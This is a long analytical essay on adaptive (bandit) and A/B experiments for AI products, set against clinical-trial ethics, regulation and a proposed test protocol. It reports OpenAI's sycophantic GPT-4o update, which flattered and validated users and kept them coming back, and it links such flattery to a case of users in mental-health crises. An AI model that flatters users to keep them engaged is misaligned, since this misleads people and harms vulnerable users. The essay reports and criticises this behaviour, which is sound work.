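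The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees described a much more specific warning than OpenAI did.

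HH reached all users on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began at once. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A test of HH against GG could at most have shown which was more sycophantic, because neither version was known to be free of the problem. The trial of rofecoxib against naproxen had the same limitation.

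### What a bandit would have done with HH

OpenAI ran an A/B test, and people decided what to do with the results. A bandit rewarded for either users' preferences or their daily returns would almost certainly have sent more people to HH, which led on both. The size of the lead is not public, but a small one would have been enough. Suppose 61 percent of HH's users came back the next day, compared with 60 percent for the existing version. After 20,000 people had tried each, Thompson sampling would send about 98 percent of new users to HH. Those 40,000 people would have been fewer than one in 10,000 of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

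The testers' doubts would not have slowed the bandit, and they did not stop OpenAI's managers from giving HH to everyone within two days. A bandit limited to 1 percent of users would have exposed far fewer people to HH than that launch did, but one without a limit could have moved nearly all the traffic to HH before anyone met to consider the objection.

It is less clear whether a bandit would have moved people back. The public complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, while people in the A/B test had liked the same model. If ratings and return rates stayed high among everyone else, the bandit would have kept sending people to HH all weekend. OpenAI was watching user feedback at the time but has not published the figures.

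In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but coming back every day is already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and it favoured HH too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly describes two experiments on personal conflicts in which people exposed to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right, less willing to apologise, and more likely to say they would use it again.

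Usage is a risky reward for another reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distress may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Either way, a bandit that counts usage as success would count these people as its best results, and one that counts requests instead of users would give them extra weight.

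OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so a bandit could not have responded to those signs. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody can say how many of these crises HH caused, if any. HH was the default for only about three days, and GG was the default before and after.

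The conflict between safety and popularity returned with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A bandit choosing between the two models then, and rewarded when users came back each day, might well have moved people back to GPT-4o, the less safe model.

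The more often a developer selects on such a reward, the more strongly it shapes the product. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that an A/B test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update, namely whether to ship it. Picking the best of eight versions supplies three bits. A bandit that chose among dozens of new prompts every week would apply far more selection over a year, even if each choice made only a small difference. Training on the ratings has a stronger effect still, because it changes the model itself.

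After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates before launch. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. The last promise matters most for a bandit because it lets a tester's judgement override the reward.

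### Faulty servers behind Claude in 2025

The GPT-4o update behaved as its training had encouraged. In August and September 2025, by contrast, some users of Anthropic's Claude got bad answers because of faults in the systems running the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies a routing error, a bad server setting and a compiler bug, which overlapped.

The routing error began on 5 August, when about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work among its machines sent more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely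 to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The bad setting, on servers that used Google's TPU chips, sometimes made very unlikely words probable. Some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. The setting affected two of the larger Opus models for up to four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine.

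The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and this one mishandled a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, sometimes dropping the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching debugging tools on or off could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the small model Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there anyway.

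Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a canary release, had missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which made the damage harder to measure, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in routing.

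### How such faults would distort a comparison

These faults would have affected any experiment running at the time, though Anthropic was not comparing arms. They would probably have affected two system prompts equally if both were tested on the same servers, but they would have made it unfair to compare Sonnet 4 with another model, or Anthropic's own service with a partner's. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

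Suppose configurations A and B both normally succeed on 80 percent of requests, but a routing error affects only A, and misrouted requests succeed only half the time. If 0.8 percent of A's requests are misrouted, its success rate falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, which few tests would detect. If 16 percent are misrouted, its success rate falls to 75.2 percent. If the experiment starts during the hour when 16 percent are misrouted, and each configuration receives 2,000 requests, Thompson sampling will then send A about one in 7,500 new requests.

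Once engineers repair the servers, A is as good as B again, but the algorithm sends A so few requests that its record would barely change. A's share would continue to fall, eventually to one request in several million, because B's growing record makes it more and more certain that B's true rate is higher than A's recorded one. An A/B test would also give a misleading average for the first day, but it would keep sending A half the traffic, so the later results would show the recovery.

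Inverse-probability weighting does not solve this problem, because it does not account for which server answered each request. If the error affected both arms equally but worsened while their shares of traffic were changing, pooling the results would create a false difference, as in the two-week drift example. To correct for either problem, the analyst needs a record of each request's route.

Sticky routing also makes it harder to compare arms. Suppose 1,000 users send ten requests each, and 16 percent of requests go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about 83 percent of users would have at least one misrouted, but almost nobody would have more than five. If routing were perfectly sticky, 160 users would have every request misrouted and the other 840 would have none. The average is the same, but the random error in the misrouted share is about three times as large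 with sticky routing, so identical arms could differ by much more than they should under an algorithm that treats requests as independent. Sticky routing could also be worse for the users it affects, since ten poor answers in a row could spoil a programmer's day's work, while one in ten is a nuisance.

The affected requests were also hard to identify at first. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status record, listed two faults on 9 September, while the company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the affected models. Its postmortem five days later described three faults and confirmed that one had affected Opus 4.1. An analyst who had removed the bad data on 9 September would have had to do so again, much like vaccine analysts whose cases are reclassified after a review.

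Anthropic might have found the routing error sooner if it had treated the two kinds of server as arms in a randomised comparison, though it would first have had to suspect the servers. Detecting a fall in success from 80 to 50 percent takes about 36 requests per arm at the usual 80 percent power. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78 percent takes about 6,500 per arm, which is still not many for a service with millions of users.

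Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a sceptical commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code, and thought the company relied too much on broad evaluations of the model. Anthropic did add an automatic check for unexpected characters, but his criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, where testing one small operation could have been more informative than testing many conversations.

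### Claude Code changes under its users

In April 2024, after complaints that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied in a comment, which Willison preserved, that the model was a static file, identical on tens of thousands of servers, and that he saw no way for it to drift. Two years later, users of Claude Code noticed a real decline even though the model files had not changed.

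Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

| In effect in 2026 | Change | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
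| 16 to 20 April | A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | Users of the affected models |

Someone who used Opus 4.6 with the default settings and often returned to old sessions would have had five different versions of the product in less than seven weeks, all running on the same model weights. The first version had lower reasoning effort, and the bug appeared on 26 March. Reasoning effort was raised again on 7 April, the bug was fixed on 10 April, and the length limit was added on 16 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported wildly different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and for what.

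Opus 4.6's behaviour changed five times in that period for some users and less often for others, so an experimenter who defined an arm as "Opus 4.6" could not have relied on theorems that assume a stable arm. Defining the arm as a complete configuration removes the ambiguity, but each change then creates a new arm with no data of its own. Version pinning can keep a configuration fixed during a test, but only if it covers the prompt, default settings and surrounding software as well as the weights.

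A bandit that doesn't account for such changes reacts to them slowly. Suppose a configuration has succeeded on 80 percent of 30,000 requests when an edit to its prompt lowers its true success rate to 77 percent, while a rival configuration succeeds on 79 percent. The first configuration must handle another 15,000 requests before its recorded average falls to 79 percent, and until then the algorithm will tend to send it most of the traffic. An algorithm can give old results less weight, but this makes its estimates noisier.

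The choice of reward would also have affected how a bandit treated the change in reasoning effort. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users had complained about long waits, so the change was not an obvious mistake. A bandit rewarded for speed would have favoured medium effort, while one rewarded for solved problems would probably have favoured high. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they would rather have the more capable setting by default.

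### Other experiments and a costly line

The deletion bug came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the reasons for its earlier decisions remain available to it. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity, but the software kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change probably also made users reach their usage limits faster.

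The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages queued on the server. The other changed how the product displayed Claude's reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers knew the bug's symptoms but still took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

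Companies often run several experiments at once and assume that each has much the same effect regardless of the others. The deletion bug is a counterexample. Suppose the bug lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the display change suppresses it in 90 percent of sessions. A test of the new software would measure an average loss of only 2 points, and a bandit might keep using the software because of some other advantage. When the display experiment ended, the loss would jump to 20 points even though the software hadn't changed. Random assignment would not have prevented this, because the test would have correctly measured an effect that depended on temporary conditions.

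An analyst also cannot measure the bug's effect by comparing affected sessions with the rest. People who return to a session after an hour may be working on longer and harder tasks, so their success rate would probably be lower even without the bug. For a fair comparison, the analyst would randomly assign users to the old or new software and include everyone in each group, whether or not they took a break.

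The prompt line told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no decline on its chosen evaluations. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests with individual lines of the prompt removed. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop with the line in place for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out.

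If that means a drop of 3 percentage points from a success rate of 80 percent, an A/B test could have detected it with about 2,900 tasks in each arm, and Claude Code has enough users for that. It is harder to know whether a task succeeded, because a programmer may accept faulty code and discover the error much later. If the reward had been a thumbs-up, shorter answers might even have scored better.

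The line took effect on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared the new model with the previous week's results for Opus 4.6 would have blamed the model for some of the damage done by the prompt. A concurrent control would have largely avoided this error, because Opus 4.6 received the same line and declined by about as much. But because the control had also changed since the previous week, the test could not have revealed that both arms had become worse.

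Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt, and has promised gradual releases and soak periods for changes that might make the model less capable. It also plans for more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public.

### Who reports the failures

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts about themselves, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the records behind them. When Fortune (2026) reported on criticism of Anthropic's openness, the company replied that it had documented the causes of the Claude Code problems in full. Anthropic gave unusually specific dates and technical details, several of them embarrassing. Still, the New York Times investigation added important facts to OpenAI's account, including that users returned to HH daily at a higher rate and that its replacement was sycophantic. No comparable investigation exists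 for either Claude incident.

Companies can also publish only the failures they notice, and users' complaints played a large part in revealing all three incidents. People complain when a programming tool forgets what it was doing, but they are less likely to complain about flattery they enjoy or a mistake they never discover. A bandit could make some faults even less visible, because a configuration that receives one request in a thousand will generate few complaints however bad it is.

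The incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many releases had no problems or had faults that were never discovered. They also cannot show that bandits are more dangerous than fixed tests, since no bandit was reported in any of the three. The closest thing to a comparison group is OpenAI's A/B test of HH, but the company has not published the ratings or return rates from that test and had no measure of sycophancy with which to compare the arms.

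## Ethical arguments about patients and users

The ethical case for adaptive allocation is that fewer people get the option that seems worse during an experiment. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a trial designer who has used Thompson's strategy finds it ironic that critics call it unethical, since Thompson wanted to avoid "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. *Adaptive Clinical Trials* summarizes a survey in which other trial experts agreed that adapting the odds of assignment and dropping futile arms early would both have ethical advantages for patients.

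In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, Hey and Kimmelman (2015) argued that adaptive allocation lacks its supposed advantage in two-arm trials and early-phase research. Their essay drew six commentaries, some of which defended the method.

### Whether shifting odds respect equipoise

Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, so a trial that assigns treatments at random needs a justification. The usual one is equipoise, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Charles Fried, who introduced the idea, meant the individual investigator's uncertainty. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that honest disagreement among expert clinicians is enough, even if each has a firm preference. On either version, nobody knowingly gives a patient inferior care.

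Adaptive odds are hard to reconcile with this justification. If early results are good evidence that treatment A is better, it is hard to justify giving anyone B, and if they are not, it is hard to justify changing the odds. The clinical researcher Scott Saxman holds that equipoise is disturbed as soon as the odds first favour one arm. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, cites Richard Royall's more drastic conclusion that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of B should give the next patient A "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

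London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, replies that this objection treats the trial as a single doctor whose mind has changed. Suppose some experts prefer A, others B and others C. A patient may properly receive any of the three, depending on which doctor they see. If a doctor may give B outright, a trial may assign it with a probability of a third or a tenth. When early results favour A, some of B's supporters change their minds and others wait for more evidence. London interprets each treatment's allocation probability as the share of fully informed experts who would recommend it. Equipoise lasts until no responsible group of experts would still recommend B.

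A critic could average these opinions and say that the profession now prefers A. London answers that no individual doctor has to follow the average. If the trial stopped as soon as the average favored A, doctors who still preferred B would keep prescribing it, and nobody would collect the evidence that might persuade them.

London's argument shows that uneven odds can be permissible, but real allocation rules do not base the odds on how many experts favor each treatment. In the first ECMO trial, the urn gave the tenth baby a 91 percent chance of being assigned ECMO. Even the finished trial convinced few doctors, so the odds had favored ECMO much more strongly than expert opinion did.

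*Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (Hey, 2019) draws a different conclusion from clinical equipoise. If experts are still uncertain, no patient gains or loses by being assigned to a particular arm, so nobody should advertise adaptive odds as a benefit. The chatbot example shows why this goes too far. After ten results for each version, the expected gap between A and B was about 17 percentage points, so raising a user's chance of getting A from 50 to 82 percent raises their expected success rate by about 5 points, even though no expert would call the matter settled.

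Sim objects that the gains from adaptive randomisation belong to the group. A patient assigned to the worse treatment gains nothing from the fact that most others received the better one, so supporters cannot claim to put the individual first. But before assignment, each patient has a higher chance of receiving the better treatment than in an even split, provided the evidence so far favours the right one. Christopher Palmer makes this point when he calls nine-to-one randomisation better for participants than one-to-one.

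Sim also warns that adaptive trials are likely to need more patients for the same power, so more people could get the worse treatment even if they are a smaller share of the trial. Uneven allocation alone does not increase that number. A trial that splits 200 patients evenly puts 100 on the worse arm. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, a fixed three-to-one split in favour of the better arm needs about 267 patients for the same precision, but only 67 of them get the worse treatment. The number can rise if the allocation odds are erratic, because planners must then enrol enough patients to make up for the runs in which the odds shift too far or in the wrong direction.

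Sim also objects that adaptive trials are inconsistent. They require one level of evidence to steer some patients away from B and a higher level to stop the trial, and Sim asks what justifies the gap. A reasonable answer is that stopping ends the learning, while shifting the odds does not. It is harder to justify keeping current patients on B when the evidence is strong enough to steer new patients away from it. They stay for the sake of the research, because moving them would ruin the comparison. Trials with fixed odds avoid the inconsistency largely by not acting on results between scheduled analyses, which does not help the patients who get the worse drug in the meantime.

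### Early and late participants

The first patients in an adaptive trial have an equal chance of getting each treatment, because there are no results to adapt to yet. Later patients benefit from the first patients' results. Saxman considers this unfair because the patients are otherwise alike. Palmer replies that the point of medical progress is to treat tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim rejects the comparison with medical progress because an investigator decides how a trial distributes its benefits, whereas nobody decides when people fall ill.

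Even so, the first patient is no worse off than under an even split. Keeping the split even throughout would disadvantage later patients without helping earlier ones. Patients who enrol late and are still assigned to B have a stronger complaint, because the evidence against B is strongest by then.

Changing odds also give patients a reason to delay enrolling, though Sim notes that this works only if others enroll first, and that very ill patients often cannot wait. Besides biasing the results, delay therefore leaves the patients who are least able to wait to enroll in the earliest stage of the trial, before much is known about the treatments.

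### Present and future patients

The patients in a trial want good treatment now, and future patients need the trial to reach the right answer. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues with success rates of 25 and 35 percent, Thompson sampling produced about five more successes among 200 patients than an even split. If it also lowered the chance that doctors later adopt the better treatment by one percentage point, there would be five fewer successes on average among 5,000 future patients, which would cancel the gain. For a common disease the loss would be far larger, but for a very rare one the patients in the trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need treatment.

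Viele points out that this conflict arises mainly in two-arm trials, and that with several active arms, adaptive odds can help patients both inside and outside the trial. In a commentary on Hey and Kimmelman, Donald Berry also defended the method's efficiency, arguing that a trial that must establish safety as well as effectiveness may need fewer patients with a four-to-one split than with an even one. Sim replies that this supports using uneven odds, which an investigator can fix in advance, but not changing the odds during the trial.

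It is often unclear from the research how much participants benefit from adaptive designs. Robertson and colleagues observe that studies of these designs report this benefit less often than power or error rates, although it is the most common reason for using them.

### Explaining odds that change

Patients must consent to take part in a trial, and their consent means little if they do not understand the trial. Many find even ordinary randomisation hard to understand. In an adaptive trial, they also need to know that their odds of getting each treatment depend on provisional results, that they may still get the treatment that is doing worse, and that the treatment now ahead may turn out to be worse.

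Sim argues that investigators should keep this information up to date for both current and new participants. Presumably, patients should be told about any results strong enough to change the odds. But patients who learn that they are on the arm that is doing worse may drop out or become discouraged, and either reaction would distort the comparison. Telling patients the odds could also reveal which treatment is doing better to staff who are supposed to assess outcomes without that knowledge.

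Many patients believe that a trial chooses their treatment to suit their own needs, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. In 2012, William Meurer and colleagues proposed adapting the odds of receiving each treatment as a partial remedy, because this design gives participants a greater chance of the better treatment. Sim replies that the odds depend on how the whole group has fared, so hearing that they are changing could strengthen a patient's belief that the treatment is chosen for them. Neither side has much evidence about what patients in adaptive trials believe.

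### The plan-mode test in Claude Code

A more basic problem for AI users is that they seldom know they are in an experiment. In March 2026 a paying user of Claude Code found out by accident while using plan mode, in which Claude proposes a plan and waits for approval before changing any code. *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (ramoz, 2026) reports that the plans had shrunk to terse bulleted lists. When the user asked why, Claude described instructions to cap plans at 40 lines, leave out any section on context, and delete prose before file paths.

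The Anthropic engineer who ran the test replied in a public discussion of the post that the plan-mode prompt had hardly changed since the Claude 3 models, and that newer models needed much less direction. The engineer suspected that shorter plans would help people reach their usage limits less often and still get similar results. The test had a few variants, and ramoz and a few thousand others had received the strictest, which had the 40-line cap. The engineer had ended the experiment because early results showed little effect on usage limits.

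ramoz wanted Anthropic to disclose such tests and let users opt out. Without disclosure, a user whose tool gets worse cannot tell whether the cause is the model, a change to the product or an experiment. The post does not measure how much damage the shorter plans did, and one person's experience cannot show whether most users were worse off. But the engineer agreed that a plan also helps the user gain confidence in what the model is about to do. A user who cannot follow a plan is less able to reject a bad one, so the cap affected human oversight as well as convenience.

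Nobody described this test as a bandit, and a person decided to stop it. If a bandit had been rewarded for keeping users below their limits, the variants would have scored nearly the same, and Thompson sampling could have sent almost everyone to the 40-line cap by chance.

### Which arguments carry over to AI users

The main ethical argument for adaptive odds is that they help participants, which assumes that the reward measures something participants want. Survival clearly qualifies, while usage limits are a mixed case, because hitting them less often pleases users and may also save the company money. If the reward is how often people return, the argument can count against the method, because shifting the odds may move users towards the version that is better for the company and worse for them. A bandit would probably have done this with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

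Equipoise carries over if London's test is restated for users. A developer could ask whether some informed person, thinking only of this user's interests, would choose the configuration for them. A somewhat shorter plan might pass, and one programmer in the discussion would have accepted one that explained more of what was about to happen and why. A variant whose only merit is that it costs less to run would fail. The test is harder to apply than in medicine because the people who know most about a new configuration usually work for the company that wants to release it.

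Equipoise among users also leaves out people who are not in the conversation. When a recruiter uses an AI system to shortlist applicants, the recruiter rates the system, and applicants it wrongly rejected have no say. A bandit would favour whichever configuration recruiters rate highest, and getting recruiters' consent would not protect the applicants. Medical ethics offers less guidance here because patients in drug trials usually bear most of the risk themselves.

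Unfairness between early and late participants matters less for deployed AI than in clinical trials, because the users are largely the same people from day to day. Someone who gets a bad configuration today can have a better one tomorrow. Few users can time their arrival to get better odds, though a business customer that stays on an old version while others try the new one acts much like a patient who waits to join a trial.

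Reversible assignment also answers Sim's question about people already on the worse arm, because a developer can move them at once. Delayed harms are hard to trace if users switch arms, which is a reason to keep users in one arm while the evidence is weak, but a poor reason to leave them there once a serious harm is evident. However, moving a recruiter to a better configuration does not help applicants the recruiter has already rejected.

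### Objections to experiments that compare acceptable options

Anger at a test does not prove that the test was wrong. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged fictional decisions. In the first, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Participants rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the precautions on every doctor's badge averaged 3.93 and putting up posters averaged 4.35, but an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other averaged 2.74.

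The pattern held when the options were two approved blood pressure drugs called only A and B, so people had no reason to prefer either. It was weaker when patients at a walk-in clinic already got whichever drug the available doctor happened to prescribe. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18 percent of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had obtained consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent made that complaint about imposing a single option on everyone, although nobody had consented to that either.

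*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) disputed the study's statistics. Suppose half the public rates badges 5 and posters 3, and the other half does the reverse. Each option averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment 3, it seems less popular than either option, yet nobody rates it below their own second choice. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this in seven of the study's nine scenarios, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

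Later surveys therefore asked each person to rate all three decisions. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 percent rated the experiment below their own least favourite option, and between 6 and 35 percent rated it above their favourite. On average, people were averse to most of the experiments, but not significantly so to trials of new drugs or vaccines for COVID-19.

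Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis reproduced the original effect but did not find it consistently in six altered versions, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the altered versions changed many details at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The evidence suggests that many people dislike some experiments more than either of the options being compared, but that this dislike depends heavily on the setting. None of these surveys shows how people would feel about a bandit.

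Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes the 2019 paper's concern that policymakers who expect objections may skip experiments or run them in secret. A software company can easily run tests in secret, and the plan-mode test shows that secrecy can make a user angrier when they find out.

### Legal duties in 2026

Most such tests face few legal requirements. In the United States, the main federal rules on research with human subjects, the Common Rule, cover studies that participating government agencies conduct or fund. They define research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. They normally don't cover a company's self-funded test to decide which prompt to ship. Meyer and colleagues note that even in hospitals, a study like the one with the badges and posters often counts as quality improvement, which requires neither consent nor review by an ethics board.

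Even when ethics boards have a say, they may not require consent. Vogt and colleagues report that boards customarily waive it for low-risk trials that would otherwise be impracticable. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers used Meta's A/B testing service to compare vaccination advertisements in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's board declared the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and supplied only totals. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* advises more care when topics are sensitive or manipulation is possible, including telling people afterwards if advance notice would spoil the experiment.

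The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is stricter about real-world testing, before sale, of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must register the test, generally obtain participants' informed consent, and make sure people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These provisions would not have covered the plan-mode test, because coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and Claude Code was already on sale. Other rules may apply to a product that counts as a medical device, and any company must keep the promises in its contracts and privacy notices.

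### When a rollout is worse than a test

A company that wants to change its product can test the change on some users or impose it on all of them. Pearson Education, which makes teaching software, showed encouraging messages to students at some schools but not others, and faced public criticism when the media reported it. Meyer and colleagues point out that the students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had assumed the messages would help and shown them to everyone, it would have made the software worse, and probably nobody would have complained. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools and health systems, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

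The argument is sound if the change is going to happen anyway and each option is acceptable on its own. But companies can also leave a product alone, and ramoz was comparing the 40-line cap with the older, longer plans. If users have no reason to want a change, testing it still exposes them to it. The argument also supports using whichever design gives the clearest answer at an acceptable risk. With two arms, that will often be a fixed split rather than a bandit.

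Anthropic's changes that spring illustrate how many more users a change can affect when it is released without a live comparison. The strictest plan-mode variant reached a few thousand people before the engineer ended it. A month later, Anthropic added a prompt line limiting the length of Claude's answers, without any live experiment that it has described, and the line reached every user of the affected models.

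## A safer design for deployment experiments

Drug regulators have spent years working out what an adaptive trial must do before they will rely on its results. Their guidance doesn't cover AI products, but a developer can take most of a test protocol from it. A few parts have to be new because, unlike a drug, an AI product can change overnight, and an overloaded server can send users to the wrong arm of the test.

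### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

In 2010 draft guidance quoted by Kairalla and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised using adaptive randomisation "cautiously" because the analysis is harder to interpret than with fixed odds. Its final guidance, in 2019, asked sponsors to limit the chance of wrong conclusions, estimate effects reliably, plan the details in advance, and stop interim results from influencing how people run the trial.

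The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and industry together, released a draft with similar aims in June 2025. According to *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025), it came five and a half years after the FDA's guidance. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) identifies drift as the main concern with response-adaptive randomisation. It also warns that a rule that follows effectiveness may leave too few patients on a treatment that works slightly less well but has a better balance of benefit and risk. This problem matters even more for AI safety. ICH suggests changing the odds of assignment to each treatment at only one or a few interim analyses. It discourages deterministic rules, which would include UCB1.

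The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials is also relevant because Thompson sampling starts from a prior, although the guidance deals with a trial's main analysis rather than with allocation. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says sponsors must provide explicit criteria for success, well-justified priors, error rates calculated in advance, and computations that a reviewer can check. Becaris Publishing adds that sponsors should check whether the prior conflicts with the data and repeat the analysis with other plausible priors. Such a check might have exposed the prior that kept a mediocre email on top for six months at JustAI.

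E20 still appears to be a draft in December 2026. The FDA's page for it, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's report on ICH's June assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), includes only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. ICH announced another adoption on 19 November, but that guideline, the subject of RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, is about how long drugs keep. Until ICH finishes E20, existing regional guidance such as the FDA's remains valid.

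*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports drug companies' complaint that the guideline seems to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one. The complaint is fair for a rare disease with few patients, but much weaker for a chatbot. A fixed split of a chatbot's traffic is cheap and usually quick, so a developer who wants a more complicated design should explain why.

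### The elements of a protocol

In the table, "trials" marks established trial practice and "extension" marks a proposal for AI that goes beyond it.

| Element | Failure it prevents | Cost | What it cannot fix | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned configurations | A product change looks like a difference between arms | Improvements have to wait | Changes outside the company, such as new search results | Extension |
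| Harm outcomes separate from the reward | A popular but harmful arm wins | People must review cases | Harms nobody thought to define | Trials |
| Simulation in advance | A design with poor error rates reaches users | Staff time | Problems nobody thought to simulate | Trials |
| Identical arms | Faulty servers or code create a false difference | Some extra traffic | Faults that hit both copies equally | Extension |
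| Initial equal split | Early bad luck starves a good arm | More early users get the worse arm | Anything that changes later | Trials |
| Minimum share for every arm | Weak arms leave too little data on harm | Reward lost throughout the test | Harms too rare for that share to reveal | Trials for the control, extension for the rest |
| Concurrent control and batched updates | Drift looks like a difference in quality | Slower adaptation | Drift that affects only one arm | Trials |
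| Assignment by user | Delayed harms count against the wrong arm | Fewer independent observations | People with several accounts | Trials |
| Logged probabilities and routes | Analysts use the wrong weights | Storage and privacy controls | An arm whose probability was zero | Trials for probabilities, extension for routes |
| Always-valid monitoring | Repeated looks raise false alarms | Wider intervals than a single look | Harms that have not surfaced yet | Trials use related methods |
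| Waiting period | Recent users make an arm look safe | Weeks of delay | Harms slower than the wait | Trials |
| Independent board | The company explains away bad news | Time, and outsiders' access to confidential data | Problems absent from the data | Trials, with added power to stop |
| Fresh test of the winner | Selection flatters the winner's record | A second test | New uses after release | Trials |

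### Before the test

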